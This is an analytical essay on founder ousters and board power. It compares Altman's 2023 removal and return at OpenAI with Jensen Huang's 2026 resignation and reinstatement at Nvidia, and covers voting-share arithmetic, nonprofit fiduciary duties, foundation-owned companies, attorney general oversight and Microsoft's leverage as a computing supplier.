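Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI. His only financial link is an old investment through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, which gives him what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure." In an interview that Vanity Fair recorded in September 2026 and published on 5 October, he said he now considers it a mistake to have taken no shares, because most people don't think about the world that way (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He said having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing."

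But a large stake would not have given Altman a vote in November 2023, because shares in the for-profit company carried no power to elect or dismiss the nonprofit's directors. According to testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion and Ilya Sutskever's about $7 billion. Neither man could have used his equity to protect or remove Altman. Sutskever used his seat on the six-member board to help remove him.

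Equity also doesn't explain which side the two men took. Sutskever voted for the removal and Brockman resigned in protest, although both had a lot to lose if the company collapsed. Their stakes were worth far less in 2023 than the trial figures, which reflect OpenAI's value in 2026. But if the staff had all moved to Microsoft, Brockman's stake might have become almost worthless, while Altman, who had no shares, would have lost almost nothing. This may even have made it a little easier for Altman to threaten to leave.

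### Free of conflicts, or hard to hold to account?

The best argument for a chief executive without equity is that he has less to gain from putting profit ahead of the company's mission. OpenAI regularly has to choose between what earns the most money and what its charitable mission requires. An executive with billions of dollars in stock would profit personally from the first option, and the directors would have to allow for that whenever they took his advice. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first after a stock market listing, even if the share price "falls a lot," and this is easier to believe from someone who would lose almost nothing if the price fell.

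A board can normally influence an executive who is paid in stock by granting more or fewer shares, delaying them, or tying them to particular results. None of this works on a chief executive who doesn't want any stock, which leaves the directors with few options between a private complaint and dismissal. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true," and went on to describe the job as the most interesting and impactful in the world. A board can't slightly reduce those rewards as a warning, the way it can reduce a stock grant.

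Disclosure is another problem. Shareholders can look up how much stock a public company's chief executive owns and work out roughly what he stands to gain. They have had to guess what Altman stands to gain, which is presumably part of what he meant about trust. An executive with no stake in his own company may also have investments in businesses that deal with it, and people who assume he is disinterested may not think to check.

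The accountability argument seems stronger for a board that wants to correct an executive without removing him, but it has limits. Equity gives an executive a reason to care about the share price, but that isn't enough reason to tell the board everything. Jensen Huang had well over $100 billion in Nvidia stock, and his directors still complained in November 2026 that he had not been candid with them.

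### How many votes a stake can buy

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company, each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, and every other share carries one. The founder's part of the total vote is then:

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Mark Zuckerberg, the co-founder of Meta, owns 13.4% of the company through shares that carry ten votes each. If everyone else's shares carry one vote each, he has about 61% of the votes (1.34 / (1.34 + 0.866)). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*, put his actual voting power at about 60%. The small difference could arise if other people also hold some ten-vote shares.

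Huang held 3.58% of Nvidia, about 870.6 million shares, according to the company's 2026 filing for its annual meeting. He was the largest individual shareholder, although the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each owned more than 7%. Every Nvidia share carries one vote, so he had the same share of the votes. If only his shares had carried ten votes each, he would have had about 27% of the votes. He would have needed 27 votes a share for a majority.

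The same formula can be applied to the older cases, on the assumption that only the founder's shares carry extra votes.

| Founder | Part of the company owned | Votes if the founder's shares carried ten each | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs, Apple, 1985 | 11.3% | 56% | 11.3% |
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | About 10% | 53% | About 16% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | None directly | None | None |
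| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | 3.58% | 27% | 3.58% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2026 | 13.4% | 61% | About 60% |

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the company for a majority. Jobs and Kalanick both owned more than that. Under Meta's rules, Jobs could have replaced the directors who sided with John Sculley. Kalanick had some extra votes, but Benchmark had them too.

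A minority shareholding can still matter. With 27% of the votes, Huang would have needed a little under a third of the other votes to win a contested board election. With 3.58% he needed almost half of them. In either case he would have had to wait for a shareholder vote, but Nvidia's bylaws let the directors remove a chief executive at any time and for any reason. Huang acknowledged this in a podcast interview in January 2026, saying that if the directors decide a chief executive isn't doing the job, "that CEO is let go."

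The founders of Anthropic and SpaceX have secured special voting rights. Where founders could be outvoted, the size of their stake seems to have made little difference to whether they lost their jobs. Altman, Huang, Kalanick and Jobs all lost theirs once the directors or main investors turned against them.

### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips on which AI companies train and run their models, and Huang had led it for all of its 33 years. The crisis began with a New York Times report that he had a close relationship with a businesswoman whom US intelligence officials suspected of spying for China. Huang publicly admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. On Sunday 8 November the board announced that it would investigate the relationship, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026).

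The board still expressed confidence in Huang's leadership when it announced the inquiry, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*, an Associated Press account (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). President Donald Trump said early that week that the FBI was investigating, but added that Huang "has done a fantastic job." Late on Wednesday 11 November, reports appeared of another alleged affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to Huang.

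On Thursday Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. The board began searching for a permanent successor and appointed its first chair, Harvey C. Jones, a venture investor who had once run the chip-design software company Synopsys. The announcement thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions."

Jones later told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily. Tian, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques of Yale maintained in their commentary *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (2026) that he had stepped down on 11 November, the day before the announcement, under pressure from the board. That is why some accounts count twelve days until his return and others eleven. A resignation can be both voluntary and made under pressure, as Kalanick's signed letter showed, and Jones's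 remarks to employees on 18 November suggest that Huang's was. He told them that the directors had acted because of Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor," which suggests that the decision was mostly theirs. On that reading, Huang's exit was a founder ouster, though less clear-cut than Altman's.

Nvidia's shares opened 14% lower according to the Associated Press and 12% lower according to NBC, but they had recovered most of the loss by midday, as Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported. The company's market value dropped below $4 trillion, at which point Huang's 3.58% stake was worth about $140 billion.

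Huang's allies started lobbying for his return within hours. Travis Kalanick was one of them, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). The group also included John Underwood, a Goldman Sachs executive, and the investors Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner. On Friday a petition called "Stand with Jensen" appeared, asking the board to reinstate Huang while an independent investigation went ahead, or until there was "compelling evidence" that the company was better off without him.

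By Sunday 15 November the petition had more than 150,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's. The organizers said that over 7,500 signatories were current Nvidia employees, but Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) cautioned that nobody could verify the signatures. Not everyone at Nvidia wanted Huang back. Kabas's *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say* later collected accounts from staff who were unhappy about the scandal and his growing closeness to Trump.

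Huang first commented publicly on Tuesday 17 November, in a post on X. He admitted to "serious mistakes in my personal life" and said he would be honored to return if the directors decided this was best for the company. They turned him down the same day. Jones opened the quarterly earnings call by telling analysts that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO." He also gave a reason in public for the first time, citing behavior "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms."

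The analysts didn't press him. Eight asked questions for about 20 minutes, and none mentioned Huang by name (Hanson, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*). They had excellent results to discuss instead. Revenue for the quarter to 25 October had risen 103% to $115.8 billion, and Kress raised the forecast for the next financial year. *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Semafor report that three directors were already pushing for Huang's return. If the report is right, the board was less united than its chair suggested.

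The refusal lasted six days. Nvidia's shares dropped sharply later that week, and other AI stocks fell with them. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some investors feared that without Huang the company might stop supporting the many smaller businesses that rely on its money and chips. On Friday Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, except the directors, who "are not in tech." That was unfair to at least Jones, who had spent years at Synopsys.

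Trump had already said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang came back. After he returned from China at the end of that week, he asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc relayed. Vance tried to get the board an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief because he didn't want to recommend someone who might "get indicted." Kress, who was running the company, had no part in the talks.

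On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped Nvidia would rehire Huang. The next morning, moments before the company announced the reinstatement, he told a PBS reporter by phone that Huang was "back where he should be" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

The directors voted unanimously to make Huang president, chief executive and a director again. In Nvidia's statement of 23 November, they said that after a series of meetings with him they were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead." They were also confident, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk. Jones remained chair, and Kress returned to being only chief financial officer. By midday the shares had risen about 34%.

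A committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, was to continue the inquiry until it reached a conclusion, and Huang promised to cooperate. Nvidia had set up a second committee to oversee export controls and national security, and it began looking for a chief compliance officer. The Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cited.

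Huang apologized to employees that week and told them he was in daily therapy. *'I made some terrible mistakes'* (Dina, 2026) reported that the shares had given back 5.86%, that Congress planned hearings for the following week, and that Trump had called a pardon an option. *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that at the same staff meeting Huang called the idea that the government had done him any special favors "completely untrue." Nvidia confirmed in its own statement that the government was involved, whether or not that was a favor.

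### What changed between the refusal and the return

The timing helps narrow down what persuaded the directors. Huang's shareholding did not change. The petition had passed 150,000 signatures two days before they turned him down, so popularity alone had not persuaded them. But between 17 and 23 November, the share price fell and the government offered its assurances.

It is hard to say whether pressure from Trump or from shareholders and employees mattered more, because the two came within days of each other. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* described shareholders and thousands of employees calling for Huang's return, but credited Trump with making it possible. Trump told CNBC that the board had decided "to do what we wanted them to do." He has an obvious interest in taking the credit, but in the same interview he conceded that the fall in the stock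 had made the directors "a lot easier to convince." The market analyst Dan Ives thought the board had no choice.

If the share price did matter, investors got their way without voting. Nvidia's shareholders had last voted on the directors in June 2026 and the next annual meeting was months away, so they could not have removed anyone that week by ordinary means. But they could sell their shares, and by selling they showed the directors, whose duty is to shareholders, that many of them thought the company was worth less without its founder. OpenAI's board had no share price to watch in 2023.

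Huang's shares probably did more to tie his fortune to Nvidia than to bring him back. He had 3.58% of the votes and never had a chance to use them. He had plenty of support from other people who stood to lose money, as did Altman, who had no shares.

This makes it harder to attribute Altman's return to OpenAI's unusual structure. After November 2023, it was reasonable to suspect that only a nonprofit board with no owners behind it could dismiss a successful founder one week and take him back the next. But Nvidia is an ordinary public company with one vote per share, and its directors also reversed themselves. They took eleven days, compared with five at OpenAI, and already had a capable successor in charge. On the execution view, better preparation should have helped the board hold out, but it appears to have delayed the reversal by only about a week.

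Tian and his co-authors were scathing about the reversal. They accepted that some founders earn a second chance, but contrasted Altman's quick return with Jobs's, which came only after he had learned how to lead. They argued that removals for misconduct or dishonesty normally follow "an altogether different script," and named Mark Hurd of HP, Harry Stonecipher of Boeing and Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's as executives who lost their jobs over relationships. All three were hired managers, not founders, and investors could imagine someone else doing the job. The comparison suggests that being a founder may protect an executive more than owning shares does, at least when the business is growing fast. The evidence is only a few famous cases, and Jobs's case shows that founders get much less protection when sales are falling.

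### How far the Nvidia case carries over

Nvidia's crisis is only a partial guide to those at frontier AI companies, because Nvidia sells them chips but does not compete with them in developing the most capable models. Its size alone gave the board's decision unusual weight. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 5% on the day Huang returned, and few chief executives could expect a president to worry about how their dismissal would affect the whole stock market. The government also had particular influence because the central allegation was about Chinese espionage. Only officials with access to the intelligence could tell the directors whether Huang was a risk, and the directors could hardly check the answer. The White House would not have this role if a board dismissed its chief executive over falling sales.

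The type of complaint also made the decision easier to reverse. A board that says it has lost trust in someone can hold some meetings and then say it has regained it. Apple's directors could not have raised the Macintosh's sales that way. Even so, Nvidia's reasons for taking Huang back don't quite match its reasons for letting him go. On 17 November, the chair had objected to behavior that broke the company's code of conduct. The statement of 23 November covered candor and national security but not the code.

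Huang's formal resignation probably made his return easier. The directors had accepted his letter, so they could later take him back without declaring that they had been wrong to dismiss him. Nvidia's chair, who had ruled out a comeback, kept the post and welcomed Huang's return. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had publicly questioned Altman's candor, and most of those who voted to remove him lost their seats.

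That may not last. On 1 December, *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that Nvidia might add directors or replace some of its 11. If those replaced are the directors who held out longest against Huang, his removal will have led to directors losing their seats much as Altman's did at OpenAI, only more slowly.

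## Boards that answer to a purpose instead of shareholders

Nvidia's directors owed a legal duty to its shareholders when they accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026 and when they took him back. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors answered to a written purpose instead.

### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity and outgrew its donations. In announcing a new structure in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and said that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. By 2023 it had four main parts, which *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* sets out:

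1. OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt nonprofit registered in Delaware. Its self-perpetuating board governed the whole organization.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, a company that the nonprofit owned and controlled. It managed the two businesses below on the nonprofit's behalf.
3. OpenAI LP, a partnership in which employees and outside investors held their stakes.
4. OpenAI LLC, in which the partnership held the majority and Microsoft a minority.

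On the account above, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI by owning the company that managed the businesses, so Microsoft could not have gained control just by buying a larger stake. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, instead describe the nonprofit as holding 51% of OpenAI's votes, which makes it sound like an ordinary majority shareholder.

OpenAI called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. But a 100-fold cap does little to change investors' incentives, because until their returns get near it, they gain from higher profits just as ordinary shareholders do.

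The contracts were more explicit than the cap. Employees and investors agreed that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The operating agreement for OpenAI LLC, as quoted by Not for Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, put the company's duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit" and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

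OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the partnership at any time, and those with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat, and venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital had no say either. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, traced the board's independence to a line in the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. But humanity can't vote directors out or sue them, so the Charter named a beneficiary without giving anyone new power to enforce the board's promise.

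### What the directors owed, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders can enforce them through votes and lawsuits. But under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

Directors of a charity also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity's purposes. According to *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025), they must act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believe serves the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes." A charity's founding documents can adjust this duty but can't cancel it.

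| | Ordinary Delaware company | OpenAI nonprofit in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must serve | The interests of the company and its shareholders | The charity's purposes |
| Who chooses the directors | Shareholders | The existing directors |
| Who can sue them for neglecting their duty | Shareholders | Usually only other directors and the state attorney general |
| Who gets what is left if it closes and pays its debts | Shareholders | Another charity, or a government for public purposes |

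Aprill and Horwitz focus mostly on directors with divided loyalties. Many American universities, for instance, have a student on the board who must vote for the good of the university even when other students want something else. By the same reasoning, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had the same duty to OpenAI's purpose as the outside directors, although all three were executives and two held valuable stakes.

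After the board removed Altman and Brockman in November 2023, its only remaining members were the four people who had voted to remove Altman. Apart from them, probably only an attorney general had the right to sue the board for betraying the charity's purpose.

### Could closing the company have served the mission?

According to the employees' open letter, the board thought that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That view is defensible, because the directors' duty was to the mission and the company was only a means of pursuing it. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would leave too little room for safety. If directors may give up the company's independence for the mission, they can presumably give up the company too. The company's investors and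 employees had accepted that risk in writing.

How far the argument goes depends on the nonprofit's exact purpose, and lawyers quote two versions of it. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* quotes the certificate of incorporation, which commits the nonprofit to the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology that will benefit the public. A board with that purpose would struggle to justify closing its research lab. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, former OpenAI employees and others, quotes a different version, probably a later amendment, in which the purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits humanity. The letter points out that OpenAI may be trying to build such a system, but "building AGI is not its mission," so this version gives directors much more freedom to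 stop.

The law requires directors' beliefs to be reasonable as well as sincere. To justify letting OpenAI collapse, its directors would have needed grounds for believing that humanity would be better off without the company than with it under Altman or another chief executive. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* advises a charity's board to show "thoughtfully and formally" how its decisions about a subsidiary support the charitable purpose, and to be especially disciplined when that purpose is vague. OpenAI's directors never published such a case for letting the company collapse.

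If the directors had not brought Altman back, most of the staff would probably have carried on similar work at Microsoft, which had said it would take anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Vasant Dhar of New York University told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter." At Microsoft, the researchers would have worked for a company with ordinary shareholders, no cap on profits and no charity in control. The nonprofit would have lost its influence over them, and its claim on future profits might have become worthless. A charity's directors may in principle shut down a business to serve the charity's purpose, but it is hard to see how this collapse would have served OpenAI's.

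### Why a board that nobody could vote out gave way

OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out. But Karen Brenner, also of New York University, told Confino that people who supply capital "have a lot to say" even when the governance documents give them no voice. OpenAI's investors could refuse to invest again, and Microsoft could withhold computing power.

The directors had the legal power to decide who was chief executive, who could sign contracts and what happened to the company's models. But those powers were of little use without staff, and the directors could not make anyone work there.

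Eldar and Orberg argue that a nonprofit's control weakens when the company it controls depends on outside investors, and they conclude that OpenAI's board yielded to Microsoft's interests. That probably overstates Microsoft's influence, since more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had also threatened to leave. After the crisis, Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, but Aprill and Horwitz warn that even a non-voting member can distort a board's decisions.

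OpenAI's directors also had nobody to turn to for help, because their board's beneficiary was humanity rather than a group of shareholders. When the directors of an ordinary company fall out with its management, a large shareholder may back them publicly or put in more money. Several such investors sided with Uber's directors against Kalanick.

The directors' duty to the mission may have been a reason to compromise. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given up a board seat to keep the nonprofit in control of a working laboratory. So the reversal doesn't prove that the directors put money before the mission.

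### Mozilla, Novo Nordisk and Hershey

No charity controlled Apple, so companies owned by foundations or trusts ought to be closer precedents. Eldar and Orberg distinguish nonprofits that own a business for its income, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, from those that control a business so that the business itself will serve a social aim, as OpenAI's nonprofit did. A foundation that depends on dividends will usually want much the same from a chief executive as other shareholders do, but a nonprofit of the second kind may not.

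Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, is the closest of the three to OpenAI. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, whose directors appointed Brendan Eich as chief executive on 24 March 2014. Eich had co-founded the Mozilla project and invented the programming language JavaScript. Critics objected to his 2008 donation of $1,000 in support of Proposition 8, a California ban on same-sex marriage. Some employees of the foundation publicly called for him to step down, and the dating site OkCupid asked visitors who used Firefox to switch to another browser. Eich resigned on 3 April.

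Mozilla said that its board had not asked Brendan Eich to resign and had tried to keep him in another senior role. If so, the board never used its formal power to dismiss him, and whether he counts as an ousted founder is debatable. He did not return to Mozilla and later co-founded Brave, a rival browser company.

Pressure from staff and the public drove a founder out of Mozilla, while staff pressure brought one back to OpenAI. Mozilla had no outside shareholders, so the weakness Eldar and Orberg emphasize can't explain what happened there. A nonprofit that owns its company outright still needs people to work for it and use its products.

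The Novo Nordisk Foundation had much more control over its company. Through a holding company, it had about 77% of the votes at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. The company cited market difficulties and the fall in its share price since mid-2024, and its chairman, Helge Lund, also mentioned the foundation's wishes. Mike Doustdar, who had run the company's international business, took over in August.

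The foundation then sought to replace more directors than the board wanted to, and in October Lund and six others announced that they would leave. In November the shareholders elected the foundation's chairman, former Novo Nordisk chief executive Lars Rebien Sørensen, to replace Lund. Unlike OpenAI's board, neither the foundation nor the company reversed course.

Jørgensen was a hired manager, not a founder, but his removal is a good test of whether a nonprofit owner can replace a chief executive and make the change last. The foundation had a majority of the votes and a complaint about results that other investors could share. Novo Nordisk also made large profits from its medicines and didn't need a new round of funding to survive.

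The foundation's control had earlier helped Novo Nordisk stay independent. In the 1990s and 2000s, as the company lost ground to competitors and considered mergers, the foundation refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave it much better off. The company kept working on GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity after several rivals abandoned similar projects, and that work became the basis of Ozempic and Wegovy. Eldar and Orberg attribute the foundation's patience mainly to its interest in long-term income. In 2023 the foundation received about $3.6 billion from the company and its other investments, and made about $1.1 billion in grants.

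The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a school for children in need, held a majority of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 its trustees wanted to sell that stake so that less of the school's money would depend on one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale could harm the town of Hershey and its workers, and a judge temporarily blocked it. On 17 September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandon the sale.

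The trustees had the votes to sell the company but could not, because a public official had the power to take them to court. Britain's Wellcome Trust had faced a similar choice about its drug company and sold its last shares in 1995. It has since funded itself from a diversified portfolio.

Hershey's shares had risen by about a quarter on news of the possible sale, then lost most of that gain when the trustees abandoned the plan. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff took this as evidence that the trust's control reduced the company's value. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, object that this is one incident at one company, and that Hershey outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around it. Neither argument is conclusive, because shares in most companies rise when a buyer appears, and a company can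 do well under one owner while being worth more to another.

### What research on foundation-owned companies has found

Denmark is the best place to find more than anecdotal evidence about such boards. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies. Most of these foundations have boards that choose their own members, and neither shareholders nor a takeover can remove them. The directors receive fixed fees, with no stock or bonuses.

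Earlier Danish studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as other companies and had steadier earnings. Standard economic theory predicts that they will perform badly, because their directors have no financial reason to work hard and almost no fear of dismissal. The studies may slightly overstate their relative profitability, because foreign buyers tend to acquire the most profitable Danish companies that foundations don't own, which removes those companies from the data. Larger foundation-owned companies do better than smaller ones.

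*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared manager departures at 394 foundation-owned companies with those at other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. After adjusting for number of managers, size, industry and profitability, foundation-owned companies had about seven fewer departures per 100 companies each year than other firms. The gap with family-owned firms was just under three, and the evidence for it was weaker. Before adjustment, foundation-owned companies averaged more departures, 0.13 a year against 0.07, but they also had more managers.

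After a year with an operating loss, departures rose by about 8.6 more per 100 companies at foundation-owned companies than at other firms, enough to cancel the usual difference of seven. Foundation-owned companies that had lost money had about seven more departures per 100 than family firms that had lost money. Foundation boards seem to be patient with managers until results turn bad, which also fits Novo Nordisk in 2025. Among larger companies, the extra reaction to losses was less certain and could have been due to chance.

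These figures cover all top managers, not just chief executives, and don't distinguish dismissals from retirements or moves to better jobs. They also don't show that foundation ownership causes stability, because a founder who wants a company to stay the same is more likely to leave it to a foundation. Selection affects the survival figures too. An estimated 30% of foundation-owned companies survived past the age of 40, compared with 10% of others, but founders usually hand over a business that has already lasted for decades. A gap remains among older companies, however. Of the firms that reached 30, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by 60, compared with 80% of the rest.

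Hansmann and Thomsen examined why some foundations did better than others. They scored 110 companies and their owners on features that might help a foundation's directors judge the business objectively, such as separate offices, outside shareholders and a limited overlap between the two boards. Companies with higher scores were more profitable. The annual return on assets averaged 6.4% where no more than two of the company's directors also sat on the foundation's board, and 3.8% where more did. Returns were highest where the boards shared one or two people, and lower where they shared nobody.

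Hansmann and Thomsen warn against reading those averages as the effect of moving a director or two. Few foundations changed their arrangements during the study, so the results mostly reflect differences between companies. When the researchers looked only at changes within each company, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

If the Danish pattern is causal, OpenAI's structure was unpromising. The same six people oversaw the charity and the business, and half of them were company executives. A separate company board that shared one or two members with the charity's board might have kept the charity's directors informed about the staff and Microsoft without putting the chief executive on the board that had to judge him.

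Money was the larger difference, and better committees would not have removed it. Danish foundation-owned companies borrow relatively little, with owners' capital covering 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other firms. Thomsen and colleagues note that this kind of ownership suits businesses that can pay for much of their own growth. OpenAI's nonprofit tried to control a company that needed billions of dollars from other people, and Danish experience offers little guidance on how to do that.

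### The attorney general's part

A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors neglect its purpose, so American states make the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for holding directors to it. For OpenAI, this meant the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, and California, where it is based.

An attorney general protects a charity's purpose and the assets dedicated to it. State law typically requires a charity's board to notify the authorities if it wants to dissolve the charity or change its purpose. Whatever the board decides, existing charitable assets must stay in charitable use. Chan Loui and Horwitz, two of the lawyers who had defended the 2023 board, wrote in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that a charity may abandon the purpose governing its assets only in "extraordinary circumstances."

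An attorney general could investigate whether directors had acted in bad faith or for personal gain when choosing a chief executive, but would have little basis for overruling an honest decision to remove or reinstate Altman. This limit is more explicit in Denmark, where the regulator checks that foundations obey the law and their charters but can't intervene in business decisions. It has ordered some foundations to pay out more money to their causes, but it can replace directors only for gross violations, which don't include poor management.

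American enforcement also depends on budgets and politics. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* warned in 2024 that regulators lacked the money to intervene effectively. In the Hershey case, by contrast, Fisher did intervene. He was running for governor when he blocked the sale, and he was defending the town's voters as well as the school. An attorney general may consider people the founder never mentioned when interpreting a charity's purpose.

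US tax law offers less protection than it might. Since 1969 it has generally prevented private foundations, which mostly rely on one donor or a few, from owning more than 20% of a business. An exception lets a foundation own a whole business and receive all its profits, but this leaves no room for outside investors. Other charities face few such limits. Eldar and Orberg think lawmakers have been wrong to worry about donors, because a donor with no stake in the business usually wants what the charity wants. They think the law should focus instead on keeping the charity's board independent of investors in its company.

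The attorneys general eventually took an active part at OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit running separate charitable projects while a new company controlled the business. The following April, the signatories of Not for Private Gain asked both officials to stop it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if it needed to, according to a later Not for Private Gain update. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with both states that allowed a more conventional company, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* reported, but kept the nonprofit in control. That process took ten months, whereas Altman was removed and reinstated within five days, far too little time for a state official to investigate whether a charity's directors are doing their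 duty.

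## Computing suppliers in the place of venture investors

Within a day and a half of Sam Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new company where he and his colleagues could work. State officials could not have acted even in the five days that he was out of his job.

Uber's venture investors had received shares, votes and board seats for their money. OpenAI's largest backer was its computing supplier, Microsoft, which had no vote on who ran the company. But OpenAI could not run its models without Microsoft's data centers.

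### What Microsoft held in November 2023

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion in three deals: $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI had received only part of it. Runtime's *Microsoft doubles down on Sam Altman* cited a Semafor report that little of the last $10 billion had arrived as cash. Microsoft had booked the rest as credits for Azure, its cloud-computing service, so OpenAI could spend it only with Microsoft.

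In return, Microsoft got an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell products based on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the terms in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. He said the deals paid Microsoft through OpenAI's Azure bills, a share of OpenAI's profits and a return on the investment (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

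GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents from the case and found that OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval for "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change in its structure. Microsoft had no such right over the choice of chief executive.

The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. A seat might not have helped much, since even Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the vote, and the four directors who removed Altman would still have been a majority on a board of seven.

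Accounts differ on how much warning Microsoft had. Confino repeated an Axios report that Nadella heard one minute before the public did. The court documents suggest that Mira Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, and that the public announcement followed immediately. The CMA put the notice at less than an hour.

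### Computing, technology and jobs

Microsoft's most drastic option was to stop supplying OpenAI with computing power. OpenAI could not simply move to another provider, according to *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023), because the chips it needed were scarce worldwide and tens of millions of paying customers depended on its models. Nadella could have threatened to cut off computing power and withhold Microsoft's next payment. OpenAI might have had a legal claim under its contract, but the damage would have been done before its lawyers could get to court. It had lost $540 million in 2022 and might not have survived without Microsoft's money.

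There is no sign that Microsoft made this threat. Nadella said publicly that he would continue to work with OpenAI, and the CMA, which read internal documents from both companies, found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. The directors knew that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers, and may have worried about that dependence without any prompting from Microsoft.

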